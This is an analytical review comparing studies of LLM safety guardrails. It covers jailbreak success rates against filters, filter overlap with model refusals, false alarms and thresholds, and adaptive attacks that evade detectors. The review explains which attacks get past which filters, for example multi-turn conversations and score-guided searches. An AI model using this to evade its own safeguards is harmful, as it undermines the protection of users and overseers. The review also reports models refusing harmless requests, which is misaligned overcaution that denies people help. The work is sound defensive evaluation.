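| Llama Guard | answers | – | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| WildGuard | answers | – | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| GuardReasoner | answers | – | 14.1% | 4.0% |

The last column is calculated from the results for the other eight sets. The Llama Guard and Prompt Guard here are the first versions, from 2023 and 2024.

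Llama Guard and Prompt Guard blocked fairly similar shares of the attempts, about 30% and 40%, but harmful answers fell by only one percentage point with Llama Guard and about seven with Prompt Guard.

In one set-up, adding a guardrail raised the rate of harmful answers, to 30.3%. The guardrail, SmoothLLM, sends the model several copies of a prompt with some of the characters changed and takes a vote on the answers. The whole rise came from ActorAttack, whose success rate went from 22.7% to 89.3%. Unlike a guardrail that only blocks, one that alters prompts can make a fixed set of attacks more successful.

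### Blocking attacks that would have failed anyway

Llama Guard blocked almost a third of the attempts but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers. This can happen when most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway, as in the GCG set. Of the 100 GCG attacks, 13 worked on the unguarded model. Llama Guard blocked 61 of the 100, including 58 of the 87 that the model resisted by itself but only three of the 13 that worked. If it had blocked both kinds at the same rate, about five of the 13 would have got through instead of ten.

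The same calculation works for all nine sets. Within each set, multiply the unguarded success rate by the share of attempts that the filter passed, then take the average:

expected success = average over the sets of (success without guardrail × pass rate).

For Llama Guard this gives 19.5%, compared with the actual 22.7%. A filter that blocks 30% of attempts might be expected to cut the rate from 23.7% to 16.6%. The drop was smaller for two reasons, each accounting for about three points. Llama Guard blocked most in the sets where the model rarely failed, such as AutoDAN, and little or nothing in the sets where the model often failed. Within the sets, it mostly blocked attacks that the model already refused.

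TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming generate new prompts each time they run, so different guardrails faced different attacks in these three sets. The other six sets used the same prompts for every guardrail. On those six, the unguarded success rate averages 10.0%. Blocks spread evenly across the prompts would have reduced it to 7.5%, but Llama Guard reduced it only to 9.1%. The changing prompts therefore did not cause the overlap.

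These six sets contain 2,215 attacks, of which 253 worked on the unguarded model. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, assuming the model answers each prompt the same way with and without a filter.

| Guardrail on prompts | Blocked among the 1,962 attacks that failed anyway | Blocked among the 253 that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 29% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard | 54% | 36% |
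| WildGuard | 66% | 53% |
| GuardReasoner | 75% | 59% |

All four filters blocked a larger share of the attacks that would have failed anyway than of the attacks that worked. These totals somewhat exaggerate how much the blocked attacks overlap with the failing ones, because more than half of the 253 working attacks come from ActorAttack, which is hard for every filter to block. Without ActorAttack, Llama Guard still blocked 38% of the failing attacks but only 16% of the working ones.

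Wang and colleagues mention overlap with the model's own refusals as a possible reason for one of their results, but don't calculate its size. The overlap probably arises because the same attacks are easy for both filters and safety-trained models to recognise. Both will probably catch a prompt that still reads like a request for something terrible. If a prompt hides its purpose well enough to get an answer from the model, it has already passed a test similar to the filter's.

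Overlap can't explain the results for output filters, though. A refusal is harmless whether or not the filter flags it, so an output filter's effect depends on how many harmful answers it catches. On the six fixed sets, Llama Guard misclassified most of the 253 harmful answers as safe. It caught only 25 by checking answers, about the same as the 23 it caught by checking prompts. GuardReasoner caught about 150 whether it checked prompts or answers.

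### How one attack set changes the average

X-Teaming accounts for a large part of the remaining harm. It worked 91% of the time on the unguarded model and 92% on the model behind GuardReasoner. The slight increase is chance, since each run uses only 100 newly generated conversations. WildGuard and Llama Guard did no better than GuardReasoner.

Without the X-Teaming set, GuardReasoner reduces harmful answers from 15.2% to 3.6%, preventing about three quarters of them. With X-Teaming included, it prevents 43%. Llama Guard prevents only 7% without the set and 4% with it. The choice of attacks therefore matters much more when judging a good filter than a bad one.

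About half of the gap between Llama Guard and GuardReasoner on the remaining eight sets comes from LLM-Fuzzer. This attack worked 49% of the time on the unguarded model, 45% with Llama Guard and 1% with GuardReasoner. It varies templates that people wrote, so its prompts probably resemble the known jailbreaks in the guards' training data. Prompt Guard, which detects attack styles, blocked all of LLM-Fuzzer's prompts.

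Weighting the nine sets equally is also a choice, and it makes the 100 X-Teaming conversations count as much as the 1,000 hand-written prompts. If every attempt counted equally instead, the unguarded model would give harmful answers to 16.1% of attacks, the model with Llama Guard to 15.1%, and the model with GuardReasoner to 7.9%. None of these weightings matches what attackers do in practice. A good filter should help a lot if a company mostly sees people pasting in jailbreaks from the internet, since GuardReasoner reduced successes in the hand-written set from 78 in 1,000 to none. It should help far less against a patient attacker with automated tools.

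### What a filter sees of a conversation

Multi-turn attacks are hard for filters that check single messages because the harm depends on how the messages fit together. For example, "Explain the third step in more detail" is harmless after a bread recipe but not after a partial answer about a weapon. The filter receives the same words in both cases, so making it stricter doesn't help, because it would flag the harmless request too. The model has the earlier turns in its context, including what "the third step" refers to, so it can answer a harmful request that the filter had no way to identify.

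The pass rates fit this explanation. GuardReasoner let through 1% of the hand-written jailbreaks but 74% of the ActorAttack prompts. WildGuard let through 3% and 76%, respectively, and Llama Guard let through 97% of the ActorAttack prompts.

An output filter has an advantage here because it reads what the model wrote. GuardReasoner reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 14.3% when it checked prompts, and to 10.7% when it checked answers. The other two guards did almost no better checking answers than checking prompts. All three output filters failed against X-Teaming, with attack success rates of 95% or 96%.

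Wang and colleagues call these three output filters "session-level" guardrails, meaning that they use the dialogue history, and conclude that attackers can readily bypass such guardrails over several turns. But the filters they label this way read one prompt and one answer rather than the whole conversation, so the result is weak evidence against a filter that reads every turn. X-Teaming also changes its approach when a conversation isn't working, which gives it more chances to exploit a filter's occasional mistakes, so missing context may not be the main reason it succeeds.

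Only GradientCuff noticeably reduced the success rate of X-Teaming attacks, and 64% still succeeded. GradientCuff examines gradients inside the guarded model, so it can't protect a model accessed only through an API.

### Pass rates on GPT-4o

Xin and colleagues are much more optimistic. They describe safety filters as currently "winning", and argue that earlier research overstated the threat from jailbreaks because it tested models without the filters real products have. They disguised 417 harmful prompts with ten published attacks, then ran six filters on the prompts and all except GradSafe, which checks only prompts, on the answers too.

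The table below shows their results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second column is the attack success rate with no filter, and the other columns show how many attempts got past each filter at both stages. Llama Guard is again the original version, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model used here as a prompted judge.

| Attack | Harmful answers, no filter | Passed by OpenAI's endpoint | Passed by Llama Guard | Passed by o3 |
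|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| TAP (rewriting by another model) | 41% | 35% | 28% | 2% |
| DrAttack (splitting the request) | 36% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| CodeChameleon (programming task) | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 5% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and scenarios) | 76% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

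These columns don't give the number of harmful answers that reach the user. Calculating it requires knowing which attempts both worked on the model and passed the filter, but Xin and colleagues report the two rates separately. They show detection and success together only for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

Take PAIR and OpenAI's endpoint. Out of 100 attempts, 54 produce a harmful answer and 50 pass the filter, so the filter blocks 50. If all 50 blocks fall on harmful answers, only four harmful answers remain. But if the filter first blocks the 46 attempts that failed anyway, it has just four blocks left for the ones that worked, and 50 harmful answers reach the user. The true success rate could be anywhere from 4% to 50%. In general,

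max(0, success + pass − 1) ≤ success with the filter ≤ min(success, pass),

where "success" is the rate without a filter and "pass" is the pass rate.

GPT-4o without a filter gives harmful answers 47% of the time, averaged over the seven attacks. The rate must be between 4% and 33% with OpenAI's endpoint, and between about 0% and 17% with Llama Guard. The published figures therefore show that both filters help, but not by how much. The overlap in the Llama-3 experiment suggests that the actual rates are above the middle of these ranges, though nobody has measured the overlap for GPT-4o.

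The result for o3 doesn't have this problem, because o3 passes so few attempts that at most 2% of them can end in a harmful answer, regardless of which ones it blocks. This is the strongest evidence in the study that a filter can stop these attacks. However, o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent per multi-turn attack, and it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues report that Prompt Guard also blocked nearly all attacks, but it flagged every harmless prompt in their test, so its block rate says little about whether it can detect attacks.

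Pass rates are also informative when attacks almost always succeed without the filter. TAP succeeded on Mistral-7B 98% of the time, and Llama Guard let through 8% of the attempts, so the success rate with the filter must be between 6% and 8%. Mistral-7B's safety training is so weak that nearly every block prevents a harmful answer.

### Numbers that can't be right

Some figures in Xin and colleagues' tables contradict each other. An attempt passes only if the filter misses both the prompt and the answer, so the pass rate can't be higher than the share of prompts the filter misses. For PAIR on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard flags 99% of the prompts, so at most 1% of attempts could pass, but the reported pass rate is 29%. For ReNeLLM on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard flags 92% of the prompts, but the reported pass rate is 21%.

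The results on GPT-4o for an attack named Adaptive look like a copying error, so the averages above exclude Adaptive. Ten of the numbers are identical to those for ReNeLLM. OpenAI's endpoint supposedly flags 76% of the prompts but passes 39% of the attempts, and Llama Guard flags 93% of the model's answers even though the attack never produced a harmful one.

OpenAI's endpoint also has the same three rates for PAIR and DrAttack on GPT-4o. This may be a coincidence, and the rates are consistent with each other. The errors don't change the general pattern, since o3 has low pass rates on all seven models in the study, but they are a good reason not to rely on any single cell.

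### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the best filters stop nearly all single-prompt attacks. GuardReasoner left a success rate of 8% or less on each of the seven single-prompt sets in the Llama-3 experiment, and o3 let through 4% or less on GPT-4o. Both also find that widely used filters miss many attacks. Nearly every attack can be detected by at least one filter, but a company usually runs only one, and it may not be the one that works.

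The main disagreement is about multi-turn attacks. Xin and colleagues say that filters can detect Crescendo well because the final conversation is still recognisably harmful. But in the Llama-3 experiment, filters did poorly on ActorAttack and had almost no effect on X-Teaming.

Strangely, however, the six filters flagged the Crescendo prompts on GPT-4o at almost the same rates as undisguised harmful prompts.

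| Filter | Crescendo prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 76% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | 95% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 47% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% |
| o3 | 98% | 99% |

Filters this different are unlikely to all react to a gradual conversation exactly as they do to a blunt request, so the text they received probably contained the harmful request in plain words. If so, the experiment doesn't test difficult conversations, in which no single message reveals the goal, and the Llama-3 experiment is the better guide.

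The experiments also tested the filters differently. Xin and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked on the models alone, then checked whether the filters would have caught them. This favours the filters, because nobody adjusted the attacks to get past them. In the Llama-3 experiment, three of the nine attacks generated new prompts against each guarded system.

Detection rates for the same filter and attack can differ widely between studies. Llama Guard flagged 16% of the DrAttack prompts aimed at Llama-3 in one study and 58% to 66% in the other, depending on which of seven models the prompts targeted. Both studies cite the original Llama Guard, so the difference must come from the underlying requests, the way the researchers ran the attack, or the filter's settings.

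### Newer measurements

Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o are both from 2024, and current models have different safety training. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both pass rates and success rates for more recent models as well. The paper mainly tests the team's own filter, also called SelfGrader, which asks a language model to grade how dangerous a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately how safe it is. The filter then combines the probabilities that the model gives to each number.

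They first repeated the Llama-3 experiment with the six fixed attack sets. Llama Guard, applied to prompts, let through 70% of the attempts and reduced success from 10.0% to 9.2%. If its blocks had been spread evenly across successful and failed attempts, success would have fallen to 7.6%. This again suggests that the guard mostly blocks attempts that would have failed anyway, but it isn't independent evidence, because the unguarded results match the earlier ones almost exactly and the team probably reused the same prompts.

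SelfGrader reduced attack success to 0.1% and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless prompts. The grader was Llama-3-8B, the same model it was protecting. A model can therefore detect attacks that succeed against it as a chatbot, so a filter and the model it protects don't have to fail on largely the same attacks. The result depended heavily on the grader's prompt, though. When Zhang and colleagues removed the graded example questions from it, harmful answers rose to 7.3% of attempts. They were also testing their own method, and such results often look worse when someone else repeats them.

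Their figures for multi-turn attacks are hard to trust. Prompt Guard let through 0% of the ActorAttack prompts when it protected Llama-3, 41% with Vicuna, 98% with Qwen3.5 and 100% with Qwen2.5. An input filter should give the same result on the same prompts whichever model it protects. Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard let through 99.5% of these prompts when it protected Llama-3. If that is correct, the average attack success rate against Prompt Guard in the newer experiment should be about 6.5%, not 2.7%. SelfGrader's result hardly depends on this set, since the attack success rate against it on the other five also averages 0.1%.

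The two studies also define the pass rate of an output filter differently. For Llama Guard filtering Llama-3's answers, Wang and colleagues report a pass rate of 22.5%, while Zhang and colleagues report 98.3%. Wang and colleagues count only the harmful answers that the filter missed, so their pass rate is identical to the attack success rate, and a filter that blocked nothing would score 23.7%. Zhang and colleagues count everything the filter let through, including refusals, which a filter should let through. Neither number is suitable for comparing an output filter with an input filter.

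Without a guardrail, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, gave harmful answers to 0.1% of the attacks on average, or three in 2,215 attempts. Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attempts on average, but none of those three. SelfGrader blocked every attempt, which prevented only three harmful answers. On a test like this, detection rates range from almost nothing to 100% while the number of harmful answers barely changes.

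This result doesn't show that Qwen3.5 can do without a guardrail. Zhang and colleagues describe the GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack prompts as made for each target model, but Prompt Guard let through exactly 8%, 42% and 94% of them for both Llama-3 and Qwen3.5. They seem to have reused prompts made against Llama-3, and such prompts often fail on other models. The six sets also leave out X-Teaming, by far the most successful attack on Llama-3. The result does show that old attacks are no longer much use for measuring how much a guardrail adds to a newer model.

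Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested more recent filters on more than ten kinds of jailbreak, again alongside a filter of their own. They count an attack as detected if the filter flags either the prompt or the answer. Llama Guard 4 detected 69% to 73% of the attacks, depending on the model behind it, and OpenAI's endpoint 33% to 40%. Checking the answers as well as the prompts added at most five points for Llama Guard 4 and almost nothing for the endpoint. (For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama Guard 4 detects slightly fewer attacks with both checks than with one, which is impossible under this definition.)

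These main results give detection rates but not attack success rates, so they leave the same wide range of possible outcomes as the GPT-4o figures. Chang and colleagues also chose three older models with weak safety training to make the guardrail's effect easier to see. Such models refuse few attacks, so a filter rarely blocks one that the model would have refused anyway. A detection rate of 70% could therefore prevent far more harm on these models than on a model that already refuses most of the attacks.

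## False alarms and the choice of threshold

An operator can make almost any guardrail catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. Most guardrails compute a score for each text and compare it with a threshold t:

flag the text if score ≥ t.

Lowering the threshold t can add flags but never remove any, so it raises the detection rate and the false-positive rate together. Suppose a guardrail gives a disguised request for weapon instructions a score of 0.5, a novelist's question about poisons 0.6, and a question about killing a frozen computer program 0.2. At a threshold of 0.7, all three pass. At 0.4, the guardrail flags the attack and the novelist's question. No threshold flags the attack alone, because the novelist's question has a higher score, so only a better classifier could separate the two.

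A moderation endpoint has a score and a threshold for each category of harm. OpenAI's built-in thresholds seem to differ between categories. In an example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.38 for graphic violence and isn't flagged in that category. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a forum thread, a developer reports that an image was flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. OpenAI calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. If that calibration holds for the developer's images, about two thirds of those flagged at 0.35 aren't violent.

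A prompted judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold. Its operator has to reword the question instead.

### Harmless prompts on dangerous subjects

Xin and colleagues measured false alarms on their 417 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreak disguise.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 77% | 5% |
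| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (judge) | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Prompt Guard's false alarms make its success against jailbreaks uninformative. Xin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, so a low threshold did not cause the false alarms. The more likely cause is that the researchers added the classifier's jailbreak score to its score for hidden instructions. The hidden-instruction label is meant for commands hidden in documents, but it may also fit ordinary requests, since they are commands too.

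o3 caught about 13 more of the 417 harmful prompts than Llama Guard did, but also flagged about 33 more of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught about 80 more harmful prompts than OpenAI's endpoint, with only about four more false alarms. Xin and colleagues tested each filter at a single setting, so it is unknown how much the endpoint would gain from lower thresholds.

The false alarms include a request for a history of bomb technology, a poem about the Holocaust, and a question about how the Columbine school shooters planned their attack. Xin and colleagues blame the filters' sensitivity to words that often appear in harmful text. For o3, the instruction may have contributed, because the model had to judge whether the text described harmful behaviour, and a question about a massacre arguably does. The "harmless" label is also debatable for some prompts, such as a request for a social media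 thread on the most common methods of suicide, which many companies would want to block.

### One million requests

Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. At Llama Guard's rates, the filter flags 960 attacks. It also flags 6% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 59,940. Only 960 of the 60,900 flags, or 1.6%, are right. In the experiment, 94% of Llama Guard's flags were right, because half of the test prompts were harmful. In general,

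share of flags that are right = a × D / (a × D + (1 − a) × F),

where a is the share of requests that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, F matters far more than D. With o3's rates, the service would catch 30 more attacks a day than with Llama Guard's and block about 80,000 more harmless requests.

The false-positive rate should be lower than 6% on real traffic, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag 999 harmless requests a day, and 49% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

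The 96% detection rate in this calculation is too high for jailbreaks because it was measured on plain harmful prompts. In the Llama-3 experiment, Llama Guard flagged about 30% of the attacks. With that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 23% of the flags would be correct.

Few benchmarks are large enough to measure a false-positive rate this low. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but a filter with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them either. On this imaginary service, a filter with a 1% rate would block almost 10,000 harmless requests a day.

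### Everyday prompts and alarming ones

One commercial filter did achieve 0.1%, but it missed many attacks. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three anonymous cloud platforms, each with all its content filters at their strictest setting, in tests completed before March 10, 2025. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The tests used 1,000 harmless prompts from collections of photography descriptions, encyclopedia questions, maths problems and Python code, and 123 jailbreaks that had all worked in earlier tests. The last column below applies the calculation above, again assuming 1,000 attacks in a million requests.

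| Input filter | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 0.7% |

(Platform 1's detection rate is uncertain. Unit 42 reports 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for.)

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were maths problems and 25 were requests to review code. All seven false alarms on the other two platforms were code reviews. An average false-alarm rate can therefore be misleading for a particular product. A maths tutoring company could hardly use Platform 3 at this setting, while a company that generates images might barely notice the false alarms.

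Wang and colleagues tested false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts: 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound harmful but aren't. On AlpacaEval, GradientCuff, the guardrail that noticeably reduced X-Teaming's success, had the highest false-positive rate, at 8.3%, or about one in 12 instructions. On OR-Bench, the highest rate was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend that has a second language model look for harmful parts of a prompt. Another version, which asks the second model to summarise the user's intention first, had less than half as many false alarms and let slightly fewer harmful answers through, so guardrails with more false alarms don't always protect better.

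Wang and colleagues give most of the other rates only in a chart and as rescaled scores in a ranking. Reversing the rescaling gives these approximate rates for OR-Bench:

| Guardrail | False alarms when checking prompts | False alarms when checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner | 10% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that the guardrail with the lowest rate, a perplexity filter, had no false alarms. If it had some, these figures could be up to about three percentage points too low. On the same assumption, Prompt Guard flagged only about 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, which supports the suspicion that its 100% rate in the other study came from how Xin and colleagues combined the scores.

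Checking answers instead of prompts cut GuardReasoner's false alarms by about four fifths, while the rate of harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in false alarms to the extra context, and an alarming question often does have an obviously harmless answer. But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of output filters. If Llama-3 itself refuses a harmless prompt, the output filter passes the refusal and the test counts no false alarm, although the user still gets no help. OR-Bench consists of prompts that tend to provoke such refusals.

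### Default settings

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rates text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks text rated medium or high in both prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. A separate yes-or-no classifier detects jailbreaks. Microsoft applies it only to prompts and lists no severity threshold for it.

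Many of the false alarms depend on how the levels are defined. The medium level for violence includes historical references to the Holocaust and to known mass shootings, even without endorsement. Blocking some of the harmless prompts in Xin and colleagues' test would therefore be correct under Microsoft's default policy. Yet the same document lists history among the contexts in which violent terms are safe, so the boundary is unclear. The default also lets some harmful material through. Instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss count as low-level self-harm content, which customers can block only by choosing a stricter setting.

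Customers of OpenAI's endpoint can set their own threshold for each category's score, but how well this works depends on the category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more of the harmful texts. A perfect classifier scores 1. In OpenAI's own tests from September 2024, the endpoint scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Customers apparently have to accept more misses or more false alarms for illicit advice than for sexual content. The comparison is rough, because this measure also depends on how common each harm is in the test data.

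### Harms without a category

Changing a threshold doesn't help with a harm that none of the categories cover. A phishing email that politely asks a bank's customers to confirm their passwords contains no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, so Microsoft's classifier should rate it safe in all four categories. Microsoft never filters content rated safe, and customers can't change this. The jailbreak detector might flag the prompt that asked for the email, but only if the prompt looks like an attack. In BELLS-O, Microsoft's text-moderation service flagged only 7% of the requests for help with malware and hacking, which is consistent with this gap in the categories. Among the AWS categories, only misconduct and prompt attack could plausibly apply to the phishing example.

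None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers political disinformation, though the "illicit" category could apply to a request for help with phishing. An invented news story about a candidate gives no instructions for a crime, and its scores should be close to those of a real news story. A threshold low enough to flag the invented story would flag the real one too.

Seven of OpenAI's 13 moderation categories, including both "illicit" ones, work only on text. An image sent without text scores exactly 0 in these categories, so no threshold above zero would flag a photographed page of shoplifting instructions as illicit.

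### How operators respond to false alarms

Raising the threshold is the usual advice for false alarms, but it can also let harmful text through. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a user who was summarising reports on wartime Sri Lanka complains that the filter flags half of the material for violence. Another reply recommends adjusting the severity threshold. Blocking only high-severity violence would probably let more of these reports through, but it would also let through some instructions for violent acts against people, which Microsoft puts in the medium level.

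Loosening a filter may also fail to stop false refusals. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reports setting the violence and self-harm filters to their least strict level and still getting refusals for medical appointment bookings and job-portal features. The model probably produced these refusals itself. Azure's filter returns an error naming the category when it blocks a prompt, but Mujtaba received an apology typical of safety training. A company that mistakes the model's refusals for filter blocks can weaken its guardrail without helping its users.

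Some operators switch off a whole category. A crime-fiction service might reasonably do this for violence, since almost every flag there would be a false alarm. It would then rely on the model's safety training to refuse real requests for help with violence. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before fully disabling its default filter.

Operators can also log flags without blocking anything. OpenAI suggests using its scores for audit trails and human review, and acting against accounts that submit flagged content. Logging doesn't stop the harmful answer, but it spares harmless users an immediate block. Review time depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per flag, the 60,900 daily flags in the example above would take about 500 hours. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 1,959 flags would take about 16 hours.

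Reviewing accounts instead of single messages can reduce this work, because jailbreakers often need several attempts. But a single flag is weak grounds for suspicion. If false alarms were independent and affected 6% of harmless requests, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have a 71% chance of at least one flag. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 2%. In practice, false alarms cluster by subject, so someone who works on the history of genocide may collect flags as quickly as an attacker.

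## Tests by attackers who adapt, and records of real misuse

When a filter blocks an attacker's prompt, the attacker can change it and try again. Most of the tests described so far don't allow for this. In these static tests, researchers run a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed for the guardrail being tested, and count an attack as failed if the guardrail blocks it.

The attacks in Xin and colleagues' experiment were made for unguarded models, so they only had to get past the models' safety training. An attacker who knew about the filter would have thrown away the prompts it flagged and kept working on the others.

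### Twenty attempts

Suppose that a filter stops 95% of attempts and that every attempt has the same, independent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.36, or 64%. The table shows the same calculation for better filters and more persistent attackers.

| Attempts | Filter stops 95% | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
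|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

An attacker who automates attempts can realistically make a thousand of them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts about a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first but eventually gave them instructions.

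Every system can therefore fail even when only a small share of attempts succeed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one for every 29 attempts, and none of the models withstood them all. These figures are for models, but the same reasoning applies to separate guardrails.

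The 64% figure is only a reference point because real attempts are not independent. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing, and a slightly reworded prompt will usually get a similar score. In the extreme case, each attacker keeps resending a single prompt, and only one attacker in 20 has a prompt that passes. The filter still stops 95% of attempts, but each attacker's chance of success stays at 5% however many times they try.

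Learning has the opposite effect, because each refusal gives the attacker some information about what the filter reacts to. If the chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 96%. The attacker can also share a prompt that works, so other people may succeed on their first attempt.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. If attempts are independent and a filter catches 95% of them, an attacker collects 19 flags on average before the first success, and an operator who reviews accounts could easily notice that many. But banning the account may not end the attack. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some criminals whose logs Cisco recovered appeared to be using compromised company accounts, so a ban would have done them little harm.

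### Twelve defences and an attacker who knows them

The broadest adaptive test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

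Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose whichever attack they expected to work best against each defence. Most of the attacks were automated searches that used the system's responses to improve the next attempt. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than measure the resources needed to break it.

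Two of the defences show most directly how much a static test can mislead. Both try to protect a model from injected instructions by changing how the prompt presents the user's task. The fixed attacks in a public benchmark had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both on the same benchmark. Defences trained into the model's weights also failed.

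Four of the 12 defences were detectors: Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. To succeed, an attack had to evade the detector and make the model behind it follow the injected instructions. These rates come from searches that made many attempts, so 71% is not the share of individual attempts that got past PIGuard.

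PIGuard was also the best system in BELLS-O's static injection tests, where it flagged 92% of the injections. The two studies used different injections, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone, but a buyer who read only the static result would expect a much stronger filter.

The attackers in the automated tests saw each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is a considerable advantage. If a change lowers a prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the filter blocks both versions. A chatbot user who sees only a stock refusal doesn't get this information, but anyone can download three of the four detectors and read the scores from their own copy. Human attackers also succeeded with limited feedback. On a selected subset of cases, the competition's hundreds of participants collectively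 broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The average participant may have done much worse than the group.

All four detectors were tested against prompt injection, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. Part of the analogy is strong, because jailbreak detectors are often the same kind of small classifier, trained on known attacks. But Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections weren't obviously harmful, and that the detectors couldn't have caught them without many more false alarms. A successful jailbreak, however, has to produce a harmful answer, which gives an output filter something to recognise, so a good output filter might work better against jailbreaks than these detectors did against injections.

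*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on jailbreaks. With filters on both prompts and answers, a standard attack had a 0% success rate on extremely dangerous requests. An attack designed for this layered defense succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% when the attackers prepared it without access to the target.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, as one part of a wider defence. The Llama-3 experiment fits this view, since GuardReasoner did far better against jailbreaks copied from the internet than against X-Teaming.

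### Hours of expert work

Adaptive tests can't distinguish a weak defence from a strong one if skilled attackers continue until they succeed, because the attack success rate then ends up near 100% for every defence. The difficulty of finding an attack matters even if one always exists, as some theoretical results imply.

AISI measures this difficulty by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests to the same system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

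The two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had found them, so success rates alone would not have shown that one system took about 40 times as much work to break. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, so the main improvement was that jailbreaks took longer to find.

Measuring how long an attacker needs to break a safeguard helps to answer practical questions that an attack success rate can't, such as how many people the safeguard will stop. If a published method can break a safeguard in 10 minutes, it will stop hardly anyone who searches for such a method. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours of original work to break excludes most people and gives the operator time to notice a series of suspicious requests. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

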